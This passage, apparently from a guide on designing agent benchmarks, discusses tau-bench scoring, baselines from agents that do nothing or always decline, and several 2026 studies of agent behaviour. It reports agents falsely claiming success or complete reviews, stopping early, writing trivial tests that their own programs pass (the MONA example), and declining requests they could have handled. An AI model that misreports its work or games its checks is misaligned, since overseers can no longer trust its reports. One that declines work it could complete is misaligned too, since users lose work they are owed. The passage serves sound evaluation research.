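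Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, announced wider corrections in *𝜏³-Bench*. They fix wrong expected actions and tighten the scoring of the airline, retail and telecom tasks, based partly on an audit by Amazon. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the corrected tasks came out in March 2026 and the maintainers marked the original version as outdated. The announcement doesn't give a score for an agent that does nothing, and a published one for the corrected tasks is hard to find.

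Tasks that call for a refusal remain common. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, partly because it contains many of them, and notes that scoring outcomes and scoring behavior give different results there. These tasks are useful, but the scorer should also check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it was refusing.

Running a silent agent costs almost nothing because it requires no model calls. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested the original tau-bench scorer this way. An empty attempt passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%), slightly below Zhu and colleagues' 6%. The same scorer correctly rejected an attempt after the researchers corrupted one database change, so a scorer can catch wrong actions and still pass an agent that does nothing.

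### What an average can hide

Suppose a customer-service agent receives 100 requests. It should decline 40, and the other 60 require a change to the database. The table shows how many requests the agent handles correctly before and after training, and how many a program that always declines handles correctly.

| Requests | Number | Before | After | Always decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should be declined | 40 | 24 | 40 | 40 |
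| Easy changes | 30 | 21 | 14 | 0 |
| Hard changes | 30 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 54 | 54 | 40 |

Average accuracy stays at 54%, but the agent has stopped completing hard requests. If it declines everything it doesn't complete, it now declines 86 requests, 46 of them wrongly. Despite this collapse, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of request, weighted equally, rises from 55% to 62%, because the gain from declining every request it should decline outweighs the loss on changes.

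The designer should therefore report success separately for each correct action and each level of difficulty, along with how often the agent chose each ending. The designer should also include a constant policy's score for comparison, as was done for Shop-R1 with a program that always terminates. Here, a policy that declines everything would earn 40 of the 54 points.

Actions that change something permanently, such as "Buy" in a shop, are worth scoring separately, because a mistaken purchase matters more than an unnecessary search. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated such actions from others, such as lookups, on the original tau-bench. Each additional mistaken change reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks.

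Constant policies can also test an agent's final reports. *Done, But Not Sure* replaced every report in completed episodes with "success", leaving the agents' other actions unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 56.4% to 45.8%, so its own reports contained useful information. The score of InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, rose from 17.4% to 29.1% because it often completed a task without reporting it.

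### Premature endings in frontier agents

Evaluations from 2026 show that capable agents still declare unfinished work done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks with a set of required files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Runs with such claims were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted.

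*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that agents that explicitly signal completion falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their AppWorld failures. False success was more common on easier tasks, because agents claimed to be finished after very little exploration. A designer who checks only the hardest tasks could miss these early stops.

*Done, But Not Sure* also measured how far agents had got when they falsely reported success. The table covers four of its models, each with 1,000 episodes. "No progress" means the agent had not moved closer to its target or changed anything relevant to the task.

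| Model | Reached the required state | Falsely reported success | False reports with no progress | Reached the state, never reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 225 | 80% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 302 | 72% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 650 | 88% | 15 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 49 | 84% | 201 |

These agents saw only camera images and got no confirmation that an action had worked, which makes false reports more likely than in most software tasks. Two of the models are much older than current frontier models. The paper doesn't determine whether the agents misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task.

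Premature claims of completion are rare in some settings. In one test for *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents had to include a progress marker in their messages, and the program stopped any attempt that broke the rules. Missing markers ended 22.7% of attempts, while premature claims ended only 1.6%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found few cases of "overselling", where an agent makes its work seem more complete or better checked than it was, in real coding sessions. The post argues that even a low rate matters because agents write so much code. Its figures are not a fair basis for ranking the models, since each one worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

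Agents can also stop at a poor solution without making a false claim. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build complete customer-service agents from a company's records. The coding agents experimented little and delivered the first design that ran. The best combination of model and coding tool, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of simulated conversations. Greater persistence alone might not have been enough to build a good agent.

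Fu describes a similar habit in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, based on experience training such agents. The agent guesses what the grader will test, writes a few easy tests of its own and stops as soon as they pass. Fu also quotes the model card for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which uses the term "agentic laziness" for stopping prematurely, giving incomplete answers and cutting corners. According to Fu, forcing the agent to continue in a loop helps a lot, which suggests that it had skill it wasn't using. However, Fu gives no success rates for this and considers the cause unclear.

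None of these evaluations showed that a training reward caused the early endings, because they tested finished models. Establishing the cause would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards. *Why do models task game* considers other explanations for false claims of completion, including a crude habit and a mistaken attempt to do what the user wanted.

The closest link to training in Fu's account is a DeepMind experiment called MONA, in which an agent learned to write both a program and its tests. It wrote a test that covered only an empty list, then a program that always returned an empty list. The program passed this test but did badly on tests the agent hadn't written.
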